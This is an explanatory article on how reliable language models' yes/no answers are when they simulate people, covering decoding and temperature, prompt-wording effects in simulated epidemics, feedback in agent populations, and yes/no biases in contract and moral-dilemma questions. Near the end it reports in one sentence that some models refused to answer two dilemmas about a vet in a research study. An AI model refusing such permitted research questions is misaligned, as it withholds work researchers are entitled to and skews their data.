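# How reliable are a language model's yes/no answers when it simulates a person?

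## How a language model is made to answer yes or no as a person

A large language model is a program that continues text: from the words so far, it computes which words are likely to come next. Social scientists, market researchers and epidemiologists use such models to stand in for people. They describe a person, put a question, and treat the model's reply as that person's decision. A model in this role is a simulated respondent. The text that the researcher sends is the prompt, and an invented but typical one runs:

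> You are Denise Walker. You are 46 years old, live in a small town and work as a school secretary. You are careful with money and dislike sudden change. A company in the next town has offered you a job that pays 10% more and adds forty minutes to your daily drive. Do you accept the offer? Answer only yes or no.

The model returns "No". A script stores a 0 next to Denise's name and moves on to the next person. The description of Denise is the persona, and the job offer is the situation. The last sentence of the prompt sets the answer format, which is how the researcher gets a decision from the model. Here, the model must answer in a single word.

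Published prompts have a similar structure. In *QSTN*, a paper on a software package for running questionnaires on language models, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) fill in a persona template with the age, marital status, race, gender, education, income, ideology and party of real survey respondents. In *Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents*, Williams, Hosseinichimeh and colleagues (2023) give each inhabitant of a simulated town a name, an age, personality traits and a few "memories", such as a cough or yesterday's case count. They then ask for a yes or no on whether that person should stay at home, along with the reasoning.

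Simulating people with a language model is attractive mainly because it is cheap and fast. Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, report that simulating 100 people who each decided once a day for 50 days cost about $2 and took two hours of computing, as of June 2023. Some researchers also hope to run studies that they cannot run with real people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, list proposals to simulate elites, small minorities and people from the past, to use questionnaires longer than people would tolerate, and to run riskier versions of designs like the Stanford Prison experiment.

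### From the prompt to a recorded decision

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, set out the steps. For every token *v* in its vocabulary the model computes a score *z*(*v*), called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(*v*) = exp(*z*(*v*)) / sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens

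After Denise's prompt, the model assigns a probability to "Yes", "No", "Well", "I" and thousands of other tokens. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the reply ends.

The rule for picking a token is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program divides every logit by a setting called temperature before it applies softmax. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, lower values favour the most likely token more strongly, and 0 stands for greedy decoding. Anthis and colleagues, in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), report that the default is 1 in most programming interfaces and that few of the simulation studies they reviewed mentioned temperature. Readers of those studies often cannot tell which decoding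 rule produced a reported share of "yes" answers.

A second program then has to read the reply. Sun and Zhang call the first token that settles the choice the pivot token. They asked GPT-4o 16,000 times to choose between two brands of diapers, or neither. Most replies opened with a phrase like "I would choose", and the pivot token was, on average, about the sixth token. If a model is told to answer only yes or no, the pivot token should come first, but models do not always comply. In *PSF-Med* (2026), a test of medical models that answer questions about images, the script searched each reply for keywords ("present" counted as yes, "absent" as no) and used the first token if it found none. It still could not classify 3.2% to 8.7% of replies, depending on the model. Most of these were refusals, digressions or hedges such as "possibly", and the researchers left them out.

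In a study by Williams and colleagues, under 0.33% of about 68,000 replies were neither yes nor no. They recorded these as "no", which meant that the simulated person went out. How such replies are handled hardly matters at that rate, but it could at 8%, particularly if a model hedges most on close decisions. Leaving out the hedged replies would then remove the cases in which the effect of a small rewording would show.

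Researchers can also block every reply except "yes" and "no". According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, a user can add a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token, where −100 effectively bans the token and 100 effectively forces its selection. Adding the same large number to "yes" and "no" blocks all other tokens without changing the difference between the two logits. The script that reads the replies then always finds a yes or no, but it also records one when the model would otherwise have answered "possibly".

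### Why close decisions are fragile

Once only two answers are in play, the outcome depends on one number, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". This difference equals the log-odds, L = ln(P(yes) / P(no)). It is positive when "yes" leads and negative when "no" leads. At temperature T, sampling gives "yes" with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−L/T))

Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are 0.4 for Denise and 4.0 for another persona. If rewording the question without changing its meaning lowers both by 0.8, "no" becomes the more likely answer for Denise, while "yes" remains more likely for the other persona.

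| Lead of "yes", before and after | "Yes" at temperature 1 | "Yes" at temperature 0.5 | "Yes" under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, then −0.4 | 60%, then 40% | 69%, then 31% | 100%, then 0% |
| 4.0, then 3.2 | 98%, then 96% | 99.97%, then 99.8% | 100%, then 100% |

The shift is the same size in every cell. When it is small, it moves the sampled share at temperature 1 by roughly P(yes) × P(no) times the shift. That product is 0.24 at a share of 60% and about 0.018 at 98%, so Denise's answer is more than thirteen times as sensitive as the other persona's. Greedy decoding turns her 20-point change into a complete reversal and hides the other persona's change.

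Sun and Zhang make the same point with prices. Under greedy decoding, a discount that raises the probability of choosing a brand from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the model's answer, but one that raises it from 0.01 to 0.49 does not. The first discount shifts the log-odds by 0.08 and the second by about 4.6.

Experiments on real models support the arithmetic, although the two described here did not use personas. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a model judged which of two texts was better. When the researchers reran an identical prompt, the verdict changed in 43.4% of cases where the model had shown no preference, and in about 5% of cases where its preference was strong. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) similarly reports that, for six models answering questions in French, small edits to the input turned right answers into wrong ones most often where the top two answers had been close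 in probability.

*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of how unrelated text shifts yes/no answers. The researchers asked small image-and-text models yes/no questions about pictures, and measured the log-odds of "yes" before and after adding an unrelated encyclopaedia passage. If L is the original log-odds, the new log-odds were close to *a* × L + *b*. For the model LLaVA-1.5-7B on one set of questions, *a* was 0.55 and *b* was −1.05, so a "yes" needed original log-odds above about 1.9 to remain a "yes" with the passage added.

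The table applies the same shift to every decision when the wording changes, but in their result the unrelated passage also shrank the large leads. With these two values, a lead of 4.0 drops to 1.15, and by the formula above the sampled share of "yes" falls from 98% to 76%. Greedy decoding, which Wang and colleagues used, would still record "yes", so an answer that looks firm under greedy decoding is weak evidence that the wording had no effect.

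The effect on a whole simulated population depends on how many of its personas are close to switching between yes and no. With greedy decoding, a shift of 0.8 flips only the personas whose lead is between 0 and 0.8. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) reports that the averages and spreads of simulated survey scores barely changed across three temperature settings, while individual respondents' scores changed considerably more. This is only partly reassuring for yes/no answers, because those scores were indices, and a single yes/no item is less able to average out such changes.

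Even temperature 0 does not guarantee the same reply every time. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) still found some variation at that setting and attributed it to rounding in the graphics processors. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

With some of the newest models, researchers no longer have these choices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave out the temperature setting. Users of these two models also cannot switch off "thinking", the reasoning that a model may write before its answer, and the model determines when and how much to think. For the preceding model, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lets users only set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset. Token probabilities are also harder to get. A user's post in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs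 support removed?* quotes an OpenAI error message saying that reasoning models do not support them.

When neither setting is available, a researcher has to run the same prompt many times and count the answers. With 100 runs of each wording, they can easily tell 60% from 40%, but they will usually miss the gap between 98% and 96%, which is smaller than its standard error. When probabilities are available, a researcher can average them instead and need fewer runs. Sun and Zhang proved that, under sampling at temperature 1 with no tokens filtered out, the average probability at the pivot token converges on the same value as the share of recorded choices, with less noise. Averaging took about a twentieth as many runs as counting with GPT-4o and about a sixth as many with the later GPT-5.2.

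### Stability, calibration and fidelity

Stability is agreement among a model's answers across repeated runs or across prompts that mean the same thing. Calibration is agreement between the probability a model gives to an answer and how often people give that answer. Fidelity is agreement with human data more broadly. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers check fidelity in several ways, including comparing individual answers, the distribution of answers in a group, and the direction and size of an experiment's effects.

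A model can do well on one of the three measures and badly on the others. Suppose that of 100 real people like Denise, 70 would accept the job and 30 would refuse, and a model answers "yes" for all of them on every run. Its answers are perfectly stable, but they are wrong for the 30 people who refuse, and its probability of "yes" is 100% when the human share is 70%.

A second model might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 for every persona. Sampling from it gives the right group share, and the model is well calibrated for the group. But two runs on the same persona disagree 42% of the time, and on average the model matches only 58 of the 100 individuals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always answering "yes" matches 70. Neither model has any information about which 30 people refuse. If the researcher sets the temperature to 0, the second model also answers "yes" every time.

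A low temperature can make a model's answers more stable but less like people's answers. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), lowering the temperature increased the error against human survey answers under every prompting method tested. Raising the temperature does not reproduce the differences between people that a survey measures either, because repeated runs of one model only add noise around a single judgment. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared how people and a model interpret words such as "only" and "even". At temperature 1.0, the model gave the highest possible rating on every "only" trial, while the human ratings varied.

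### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Prompt sensitivity is how much answers change when the prompt changes. Whether it is a fault depends on the change. Replacing a word in Denise's prompt with a synonym, or "answer only yes or no" with "answer only no or yes", doesn't change her situation, so her decision should stay the same. But if the prompt adds that she has just lost her old job, the model's log-odds should change.

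Kreutner and colleagues' software can make harmless changes to survey questions, including typing errors, synonyms, paraphrases and reversed answer options. In tests on questions with several options, 58% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers were fully robust to synonym replacement, compared with 13% for the far smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Both are older models. The software can also remove the "don't know" option or add a middle category, but these changes are harder to class as harmless. For example, someone who would have said "don't know" has to give a different answer if that option is removed.

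Williams and colleagues measured the effect of a change that should matter, the simulated person's health. In their simulated town, run on GPT-3.5, a light cough raised the log-odds of staying at home by about 5.7 compared with feeling normal. That would raise a 2% chance of staying home to about 85%, and the increase in log-odds is seven times that from the rewording in the table. It is sensible that a cough made staying home more likely, but less sensible that a fever together with a cough raised the log-odds slightly less than the light cough alone.

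A test of reliability needs both rewordings that keep the prompt's meaning and changes that alter it, because a model that says yes to every prompt would pass any test that only swaps synonyms. Williams and Hosseinichimeh tried both in the epidemic model. Replacing "knows about" with "is aware of" made no measurable difference, but telling the language model that the person already had enough savings shifted the decisions.

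## Simulated populations: one changed word in an epidemic model

In a generative agent-based model, a language model makes the decisions of every member, or agent, of a simulated population. A changed word in a simulated survey can alter only the answers, but in these models each day's answers also shape the situation the agents face the next day, so a small shift may fade or grow. The stay-at-home model of Williams and colleagues is a useful case because two of its authors later changed its prompt one phrase at a time.

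### A town that reads its own case numbers

The epidemic model's town, Dewberry Hollow, has 100 inhabitants in the basic version. They are aged 18 to 64 and have office jobs. For each of the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, emotional stability and intellect), the program randomly gives each agent the positive or negative version. A virus called Catasat is spreading. The researchers invented both names so that the language model would not rely on associations with a real place or disease.

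A simulated day runs as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 decides for each agent whether to stay at home for the entire day. The prompt includes the agent's symptoms and a newspaper report of the percentage of the town that caught new infections yesterday.
2. Agents who stay at home meet nobody. Agents who go out meet up to five others who are also out.
3. Each meeting between an infected and a susceptible agent passes on the virus with a probability of 10%.
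4. An infection lasts six days. The agent feels normal for the first two, has a light cough on days three and six, and has a fever and a cough on days four and five. After that the agent is immune.
5. The program counts the agents who are on the fourth day of their infection. The next day's newspaper reports them as new cases.

An agent who goes out and catches the virus therefore appears in everyone else's prompt some four or five days later.

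Williams and colleagues ran the town ten times under each of three conditions. With no health information in the prompt, the epidemic formed a single wave and continued until almost everyone had caught the virus. Telling agents their own symptoms lowered the peak. Adding the newspaper report lowered the peak and total cases further, and roughly doubled the length of the epidemic. In towns of 1,000 agents with the newspaper, the epidemic came in one wave when each early case would infect three others on average, and in several waves when each would infect two or 2.5.

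The newspaper strongly influenced individual decisions. In a regression on about 67,000 of them, symptoms alone gave a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit between 0 and 1) of 0.12. Adding the case figure raised it to 0.41. The effect of cases levelled off, and each further rise led fewer additional agents to stay at home.

### Five changes to the prompt

Williams and Hosseinichimeh compared the version with both symptoms and newspaper against five variants. They ran each variant five times, with 100 agents, two of them infected at the start, for at most 50 days. Their outcome was mobility, the share of agents who go out on a given day. For each variant they pooled its daily figures with those of the baseline and fitted

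mobility = b₀ + b₁ × cases + b₂ × cases² + b₃ × experiment

Here "cases" is the share of the town reported as new cases, and "experiment" is 1 for the variant and 0 for the baseline. The coefficient b₃ is the difference in mobility between the two prompts at the same level of cases.

| Change | Gap in mobility (b₃) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| "is aware of" for "knows about" | −0.015 | No |
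| "learns" for "knows" | −0.10 | Yes |
| Agent "already has enough savings" | +0.09 | Yes |
| 100 female names for 50 male and 50 female | 0.00 | No |
| 50 agents named Jose and 50 named Maria | −0.02 | No |

For the "learns" variant the fitted values were b₀ = 0.94, b₁ = −27.03 and b₂ = 196.66. On a day when the newspaper reports new infections in 2% of the town, the baseline prompt gives

0.94 − 27.03 × 0.02 + 196.66 × 0.02² = 0.478

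so about 48% of agents go out. With "learns" the figure is 38%. One verb in a prompt of well over a hundred words keeps ten more of the 100 agents at home. In log-odds, the town's average moves by about 0.4, which is a small fraction of the 5.7 that a light cough added in the original model. It shows at the level of the town because at 2% cases many agents are close to switching.

Williams and Hosseinichimeh had predicted this result. They reasoned that someone who "learns" about a virus has only just heard of it and would be more careful, so they class the change as a difference in meaning. That is defensible, but a researcher writing the prompt for the first time could easily have chosen either verb and would have had no reason to expect a ten-point difference.

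The researchers expected agents with savings to stay home more, but these agents went out more. They tentatively suggest that ChatGPT assumes people who work without needing the money enjoy their work. The wording could also explain the result. The new sentence, "Even though [name] already has enough savings, [name] goes to work to earn money", replaced one in which the agent works to support themselves. "Even though" implies that the agent goes to work regardless, so the test changed more than the bank balance. In a second regression, which let the gap vary with cases, the gap grew as the reason to stay home did, from about 2 points with no cases to 8 points at 2% and 14 points at 4%.

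The result for names is harder to interpret because the two studies conflict. In the 2023 regression on individual decisions, male and female agents differed by 0.84 in their log-odds of staying at home, with personality traits and age held constant. This was a larger effect than that of conscientiousness (0.70). The prompt never stated an agent's sex, so the language model could infer it only from the name. If the gap were real, giving the whole town female names should have changed mobility by several points on a day when about half the agents go out. The later study found a difference of 0.00. The 2023 figure comes from a single town of 1,000 agents and the later one from ten runs of 100, and neither is strong enough evidence to reject the other.

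### How far the five tests reach

A result that is not statistically significant does not prove that two prompts are equivalent. To show equivalence, a researcher must first state the largest difference that would not matter, say three points of mobility, and then show that the confidence interval for the difference lies inside that range. Williams and Hosseinichimeh's table gives coefficients and significance stars but no standard errors, so readers cannot make this check for "is aware of".

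Comparing the five regressions gives a rough idea of the method's precision, because each pools the same baseline prompt with a different variant. At 2% cases, their estimates of baseline mobility range from 48% to 52%. The "learns" effect is larger than this four-point spread, but a real effect of two or three points could go undetected.

The formula also fails at high case numbers. At 5% new cases, it predicts baseline mobility of 8% and an impossible −2% with "learns". The ten-point gap is an average over the simulated days, and it must shrink when nearly everyone is already at home.

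A more serious problem is that the regression treats every day as a separate observation. The "learns" comparison has 381 days, but they come from only ten epidemics. Days within a run resemble one another, partly because the same 100 personalities live in the town throughout. If the unexplained part of mobility has a correlation of 0.1 between days of the same run, the 381 days give about as much information on the effect of the prompt as 81 independent days. An effect that only just reached p < 0.001 would then not be significant at the 5% level. Using one number per run to compare the five baseline runs with the five "learns" runs would avoid the problem. If all five runs of one prompt lay above all five of the other, a test that reshuffles the runs between prompts would give a two-sided p-value of 0.008.

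The paper notes two limitations. The experiment used only one pair of synonyms, and a very close one, and the results may hold only for ChatGPT, possibly only for the version used. Although the paper is dated 2026, its figures for running costs date from June 2023, and it does not test a current model.

The prompt asked for the agent's reasoning as well as its decision, and an experiment on another simulated population suggests that this matters. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, asked the model DeepSeek to decide whether simulated households work and how much they spend, fitted a small statistical model to the replies, and used it to run an economy of 100 households and measure the correlation between unemployment and inflation. Describing the same inflation figure in more dramatic language changed the correlation from −0.43 to +0.04 when DeepSeek answered without reasoning,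 but only from −0.73 to −0.66 when it reasoned first. The "is aware of" result may therefore not carry over to prompts that allow only "yes" or "no".

Williams and Hosseinichimeh conclude that the prompt affects the results but that the general response to rising cases is robust. Their numbers support this. In the regression above, raising new cases from zero to 4% cuts baseline mobility from 94% to 17%, a far larger change than any of the five edits produced, and mobility fell steeply as cases rose in all five comparisons. A modeller can rely on the direction of that response, at least for the ChatGPT of 2023, but much less on the number of agents at home on a given day.

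### The same decisions from other language models

Williams's 2026 dissertation tested the effect of changing the language model instead of the prompt, using 21 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same stay-at-home framework. In most of them, a persona's characteristics pushed the decision in the same direction, but the strength of the effect varied several-fold. A model's size, version, knowledge cutoff and release date did not predict how its agents would behave collectively, so a researcher cannot assume that a newer or larger model will behave more like the previous one or more like people.

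Williams also found that a trait's effect on the decision changes when the reply mentions that trait. The dissertation's conclusion is that generative agent-based models are most defensible for qualitative claims and weakest for the quantitative ones that modellers most often want to make. On that reading, the 0.70 for conscientiousness is evidence of the effect's direction, but its size is specific to GPT-3.5.

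Itkin's reproduction of the epidemic, which used 462 decisions that DeepSeek made on the original prompt, supports the same conclusion. As in 2023, symptoms and reported cases both made staying at home more likely, and the effect of cases levelled off. The estimated strength of the response changed with the model, however. The squared term that describes the levelling was −1.77, against −0.65 in the original. Itkin then put the fitted response into a standard epidemic model. Compared with a run without feedback, the response cut the peak to a seventh of its height and roughly doubled the epidemic's duration. It produced one wave for a fast-spreading virus and several for a slower one.

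*The Epi-LLM Framework* (2026) likewise reports that the choice of language model is a key factor in how a simulated epidemic develops. It also reports that naming a place in the prompt did not by itself change how agents behaved, so a researcher who wants to simulate different cultures has to describe the attitudes and norms that should differ.

### A simulation without feedback to the answers

*An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues, 2026) simulates whether people with flu-like symptoms report them to the health authority. The agents live in downtown Atlanta and San Francisco, with ages, incomes and other characteristics drawn from census data. Before running the simulation, the researchers asked four open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters about every combination of age group, race, gender, education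 and income, at least five times each, and stored the counts of "yes" and "no". When an agent develops symptoms, the program draws one of the stored answers for that type of person.

The study compared five prompts. The simplest gave basic demographics and asked about reporting symptoms, and close to 90% of the answers were "yes". Mentioning a household member's earlier decision lowered this to 55–65%. Prompts that asked for a reason or mentioned testing and quarantine reduced reporting sharply in Atlanta but only slightly in San Francisco. But under every prompt, high-income agents reported more often than low-income agents, and reporting rose with education.

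Khaokaew and colleagues attribute the shifts to context rather than superficial wording. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because no two of the five prompts differ only in wording. A person facing two weeks of quarantine has reason to hesitate, so part of the change is probably sensible. The format is also odd, because the question begins "How likely are you to" but the answer must be yes or no. The model therefore has to set its own cut-off for a yes.

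Changing the base prompt moved the average reporting rate by 25 to 35 points, far more than the public health messages whose effect the simulation was built to study. Adding those messages to the prompt moved the rate from 65.4% to 63.9% in Atlanta and from 64.7% to 65.9% in San Francisco. A health department would learn little about whether the messages work from a change of one or two points, because an equally reasonable prompt could have produced a quite different starting level.

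Because the stored answers stay fixed during a run, rising case numbers do not make agents more or less willing to report. The share of symptomatic cases that are recorded therefore changes in proportion to the share of "yes" answers. In this model, an agent who says "yes" has about a 52% chance of becoming a recorded case, through either a positive test or a doctor's diagnosis. If the share of "yes" answers falls by a third, from 90% to 60%, the recorded share also falls by a third, from about 47% to 32%.

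### Line breaks, apostrophes and a reworded yes/no question

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024; a different Williams) reports that even whitespace can change the result of a simulated society. The researchers simulated groups of people with opinions on a free market versus a planned economy. Each agent's opinion starts as a number, which the language model turns into a tweet. Other agents read the tweets in their network and state a new opinion, which a final prompt converts back into a number between −5 and 5. The researchers compared the result with a classical mathematical model in which people adopt the average opinion of the contacts whose views are already close to their own.

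One test removed all line breaks and apostrophes from the prompts. With Llama 3, this raised the share of updates in which the opinion had the wrong sign (positive, negative or neutral) from 9.0% to 11.8% on average. The share rose in eleven of the twelve settings and fell in none. With Llama 2, the average stayed at 11.1%. The paper's main example is weaker evidence because it comes from a single setting, in which the average distance between Llama 3 and the mathematical model fell from 2.1 to 1.2, making the simulation more accurate. In the other 23 comparisons across the two models and twelve settings, that distance changed by 0.4 or less.

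Rewording the final prompt had a larger effect. The original asked whether a text's author supports a given economic system, "yes" or "no", and the new version asked which of the two systems the author supports. With Llama 2, the share of wrong signs rose in all four settings, from 15.5% to 18.4% in the mildest case and from 11.8% to 44.0% in the worst. Ju and colleagues treat the two questions as identical in meaning, but only the original has an answer that fits an undecided author, which is "no".

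The model answered this yes/no question after the simulated person had already spoken. It was acting as a reader classifying the person's text, and the error arose in that classification. When a simulated population seems to change its mind after a prompt edit, a researcher should first check whether the agents' statements changed or only how the model classified them.

Ju and colleagues started each step from the opinions in the mathematical model, so the language model's errors did not carry over to the next step. Their percentages describe single updates and do not show what would happen over a long run.

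### When feedback damps or amplifies a shift

In Dewberry Hollow, feedback works against the effect of a changed word. If "learns" keeps more agents at home, fewer catch the virus, the newspaper reports fewer cases, and agents become more willing to go out. The regression allows a rough estimate of this offset. When new cases are near 2%, one additional percentage point of cases lowers mobility by about 19 points. The estimate also assumes, as a simplification, that reported cases are proportional to mobility one cycle earlier. With 48% of agents out and 2% new cases, each additional point of mobility then adds about 0.04 points of cases, which lowers mobility by about 0.8 points in the next cycle.

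Replacing "knows" with "learns" lowers mobility by 10 points in the first cycle. Cases then drop, so mobility in the second cycle is only 2 points below its old level. In the third it is 8.4 points below. The swings narrow until mobility settles 5.6 points below its old level (10 divided by 1.8), so feedback removes almost half of the effect. A comparison of the towns' average mobility might therefore show a smaller gap than the regression, which compares mobility at equal case numbers.

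Feedback can oppose a change and still produce larger swings. An infection requires two people to be out, so cases may rise more than proportionally with mobility. If each extra point of mobility lowered mobility in the next cycle by 1.6 points instead of 0.8, the same change of wording would put mobility 10 points below its old level, then 6 above, then almost 20 below. Agents that overreact to news several days old can create such waves, and two runs with slightly different prompts may be at opposite points of a wave on the same day.

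Itkin gives a general rule for how far errors can build up. Let ε be the largest error that a single step introduces, and let L be the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing deviation. After T steps the total deviation is at most

ε × (Lᵀ − 1) / (L − 1)

If L is below 1, the deviation never exceeds ε / (1 − L), however long the simulation runs, but if L is above 1, the limit grows exponentially. In the example, with ε = 10 points and L = 0.8, this worst-case limit is 50 points. That is far more than the 5.6 points at which mobility settles, because the limit doesn't account for successive effects partly cancelling.

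Traffic congestion limits itself in a similar way, because drivers leave a road when crowding slows it. When Itkin fitted a rule to DeepSeek's route choices and simulated 16 travellers on two routes, average travel time came within 4.7% of the theoretical equilibrium, although individual travellers kept switching routes.

Feedback amplifies a shift when agents copy one another. In *Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Ghaffarzadegan, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) built a deliberately simple teaching example in which a company's workers choose between blue and green shirts, and a norm can spread among them. They also tested several changes to the prompt. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (2026) cites this tutorial as showing that outcomes can be sensitive to the wording and ordering of a prompt.

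The mathematics of imitation explains why such a model can be sensitive to small changes. De Marzo, Castellano and García showed language models the opinions of their peers and used a single number, β, to describe how readily the models adopt the majority view. If m is the lead of one option over the other (0.02 when the split is 51 to 49), the lead in the next round is tanh(β × m), where tanh is an S-shaped function that never exceeds 1. Itkin proves that an even split is stable when β is below 1 and unstable when it is above 1. Itkin measured a β of about 1.9 for DeepSeek.

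Suppose the shirt wearers imitated one another that strongly, and the order of the colours in the prompt gave blue a lead of 51 to 49 on the first day. Blue would have about 72% after five more rounds and 96% after eight. If the prompt had mentioned green first, green could have won by the same margin. With β at 0.8, the lead would die out. Under the stronger imitation, a one-point shift in individual answers can decide the outcome for the whole company, even though it is too small to detect in most of the experiments above.

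Names can also matter in a population that reinforces its own choices. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (Lu, Aleta and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 agents joined an online social network one after another and chose whom to befriend. They saw each member's number of friends and name, which was a random string of three characters. A few members became hubs to which nearly everyone else connected, because each newcomer in turn preferred certain names. When the researchers reshuffled the names at each step, the hubs lost this advantage and the network looked much more like those that form when newcomers prefer well-connected members. In Dewberry Hollow, the program picks who meets whom, so a preference for certain names could not build up in this way.

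## Experiments that reverse the question or the order of the answers

Reversing the question makes a fault easier to identify than comparing prompts that use "learns" and "knows". Researchers can disagree about whether those words mean the same thing, but they know beforehand how the answers to a question and its reverse should relate. If 60% of simulated people say "yes" to "Do you accept the offer?", about 40% should say "yes" to "Do you turn the offer down?" If the two shares do not add up to roughly 100%, something other than the decision is affecting the answers, such as a bias towards "yes" or "no".

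### Agreement bias in people and in older models

People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. More people may say "yes" to "Is the weather good?" than would pick "good" when asked "Is the weather good or bad?" One possible reason is that respondents don't like to contradict the presumed authority behind a questionnaire. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick put the effect at around 10%, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025). In written surveys, people also favour options near the top of the list.

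In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether models share these habits. They took questions from a US opinion survey and wrote a second version of each. One question asked whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The second version asked "Wouldn't you agree" that it was more united, with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers. The study had 176 such pairs, and another 271 in which only the order of the answers changed. They drew 50 answers to each version from nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation.

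No model shifted in the human direction on all five biases in the study. Every model also changed its answers significantly when the questions contained typing errors, which people ignore, so a significant shift after a rewording was poor evidence that a model had picked up a human bias. The Llama 2 chat models, which were further trained on human ratings, reacted less than the base models to the wordings that sway people and more to the typing errors.

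These models are several generations old. Braun also points to a flaw in the agreement test. "Wouldn't you agree?" is a negative question, so it isn't always clear whether "yes" means agreement.

### One-word answers about contracts

Braun tested five newer models on nine tasks with legal texts, such as judging whether a contract clause is valid or a sentence is a definition. Seven tasks were in English, one in German and one in Polish. The models had to reply with one word, and every question came in five wordings:

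- "What kind of clause is this?", with the answers "valid" and "void"
- "Is this clause valid?"
- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

In English, the models called fewer clauses valid in the second and third wordings than in the first, the opposite of what the human bias would predict. GPT-4o chose the first option ("valid" in this example) in 63% of cases, but said "yes" to the plain yes/no question in only 37%. The other four models also said "yes" less often than they chose the first option. In the "disagree" wording, where "no" means that the clause is valid, four of the five models answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the first wording. Braun concludes that in English the models tend towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement, and that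 German and Polish show no clear pattern.

The counts in the paper do not support the part about "disagree". A "no" to that question corresponds to the first option, which GPT-4o had chosen 2,129 times. A consistent model would answer "no" about 2,129 times, but GPT-4o did so 1,476 times. Braun instead compares the 1,476 with the wrong baseline, the 1,265 times GPT-4o had chosen the second option. Compared with how often they had chosen the first option, all five models answered "no" too rarely.

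The table applies the test from the start of this section to the English counts. A consistent model would have zero in the last column, which is calculated from unrounded figures.

| Model | First option, two-option wording | "Yes" to "agree?" | "Yes" to "disagree?" | Two "yes" shares minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | +26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | +20 |
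| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | +28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | −2 |

On this measure, four of the five models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o leans neither way. In Polish, all five lean towards "yes", by 7 to 62 points. In German, the results range from 15 points towards "no" to 34 points towards "yes". Misreading may explain some of this, since Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" to both questions at similar rates, as it would if it treated "disagree" as "agree".

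A pull towards "no" cannot explain one part of the English result. Every model endorsed the first option less often in the "agree" and "disagree" wordings than in the two-option wording, but a pull towards "no" would have raised endorsement in the "disagree" wording. The order of the options might explain the difference, because the two-option wording always named the same option first, and a preference for the first-named answer would have inflated that option's share. Braun did not vary the order separately and used only one prompt for each wording, so the data cannot show whether order was the cause.

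### Moral dilemmas and the preference for inaction

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, applied the test to moral dilemmas and compared models with people. Their main finding on reversals, as Huang (2026) describes it in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, was that models too often gave the same answer to a question and to its opposite. Models were far more inconsistent than people, and the inconsistency was stable across repeated runs.

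Huang later put question pairs of this kind to three newer models with reasoning switched off. Some pairs come word for word from the earlier study, and Huang completed the others in the same style. The published rates imply that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both questions in 86% of pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 61%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna in 40%. Each model answered "yes" to both in at most 7% of pairs.

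Omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action, could also lead a model to say "no" often, because "no" in a moral dilemma frequently means doing nothing. Reversing the question distinguishes this bias from a bias toward the word "no". A model with only omission bias would say "no" to "Should she intervene?" and "yes" to "Should she stay out of it?", while a model biased toward the word would say "no" to both. Omission bias also does not apply to the contract questions, where nobody has to choose between acting and not acting.

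### Verdict, word and position

When the model answers "No" for Denise, it is rejecting the job offer, using the word "no", and picking the second of the two options listed in the prompt. If rewording the question changes the reply, any of these three could be responsible, and a single reversal cannot show which.

Huang separated them by varying each one independently. The study covers 20 moral dilemmas, most of them based on historical events. Each dilemma has one course that causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good (the cost–benefit course) and another that follows the rule. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered in 23 configurations that differed in how much reasoning the request allowed. The models received about 1.35 million separate requests at temperature 1, nearly all in July and August 2026. The main results use 18 dilemmas because some models refused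 to answer the two about a vet.

The crossing has three parts:

1. The question asks either "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?", with the rest of the text unchanged.
2. The instruction lists the answers either as "yes or no" or as "no or yes".
3. In a further set of prompts, letters replace the words. "A" stands for yes and "B" for no in half of them, and the reverse in the other half.

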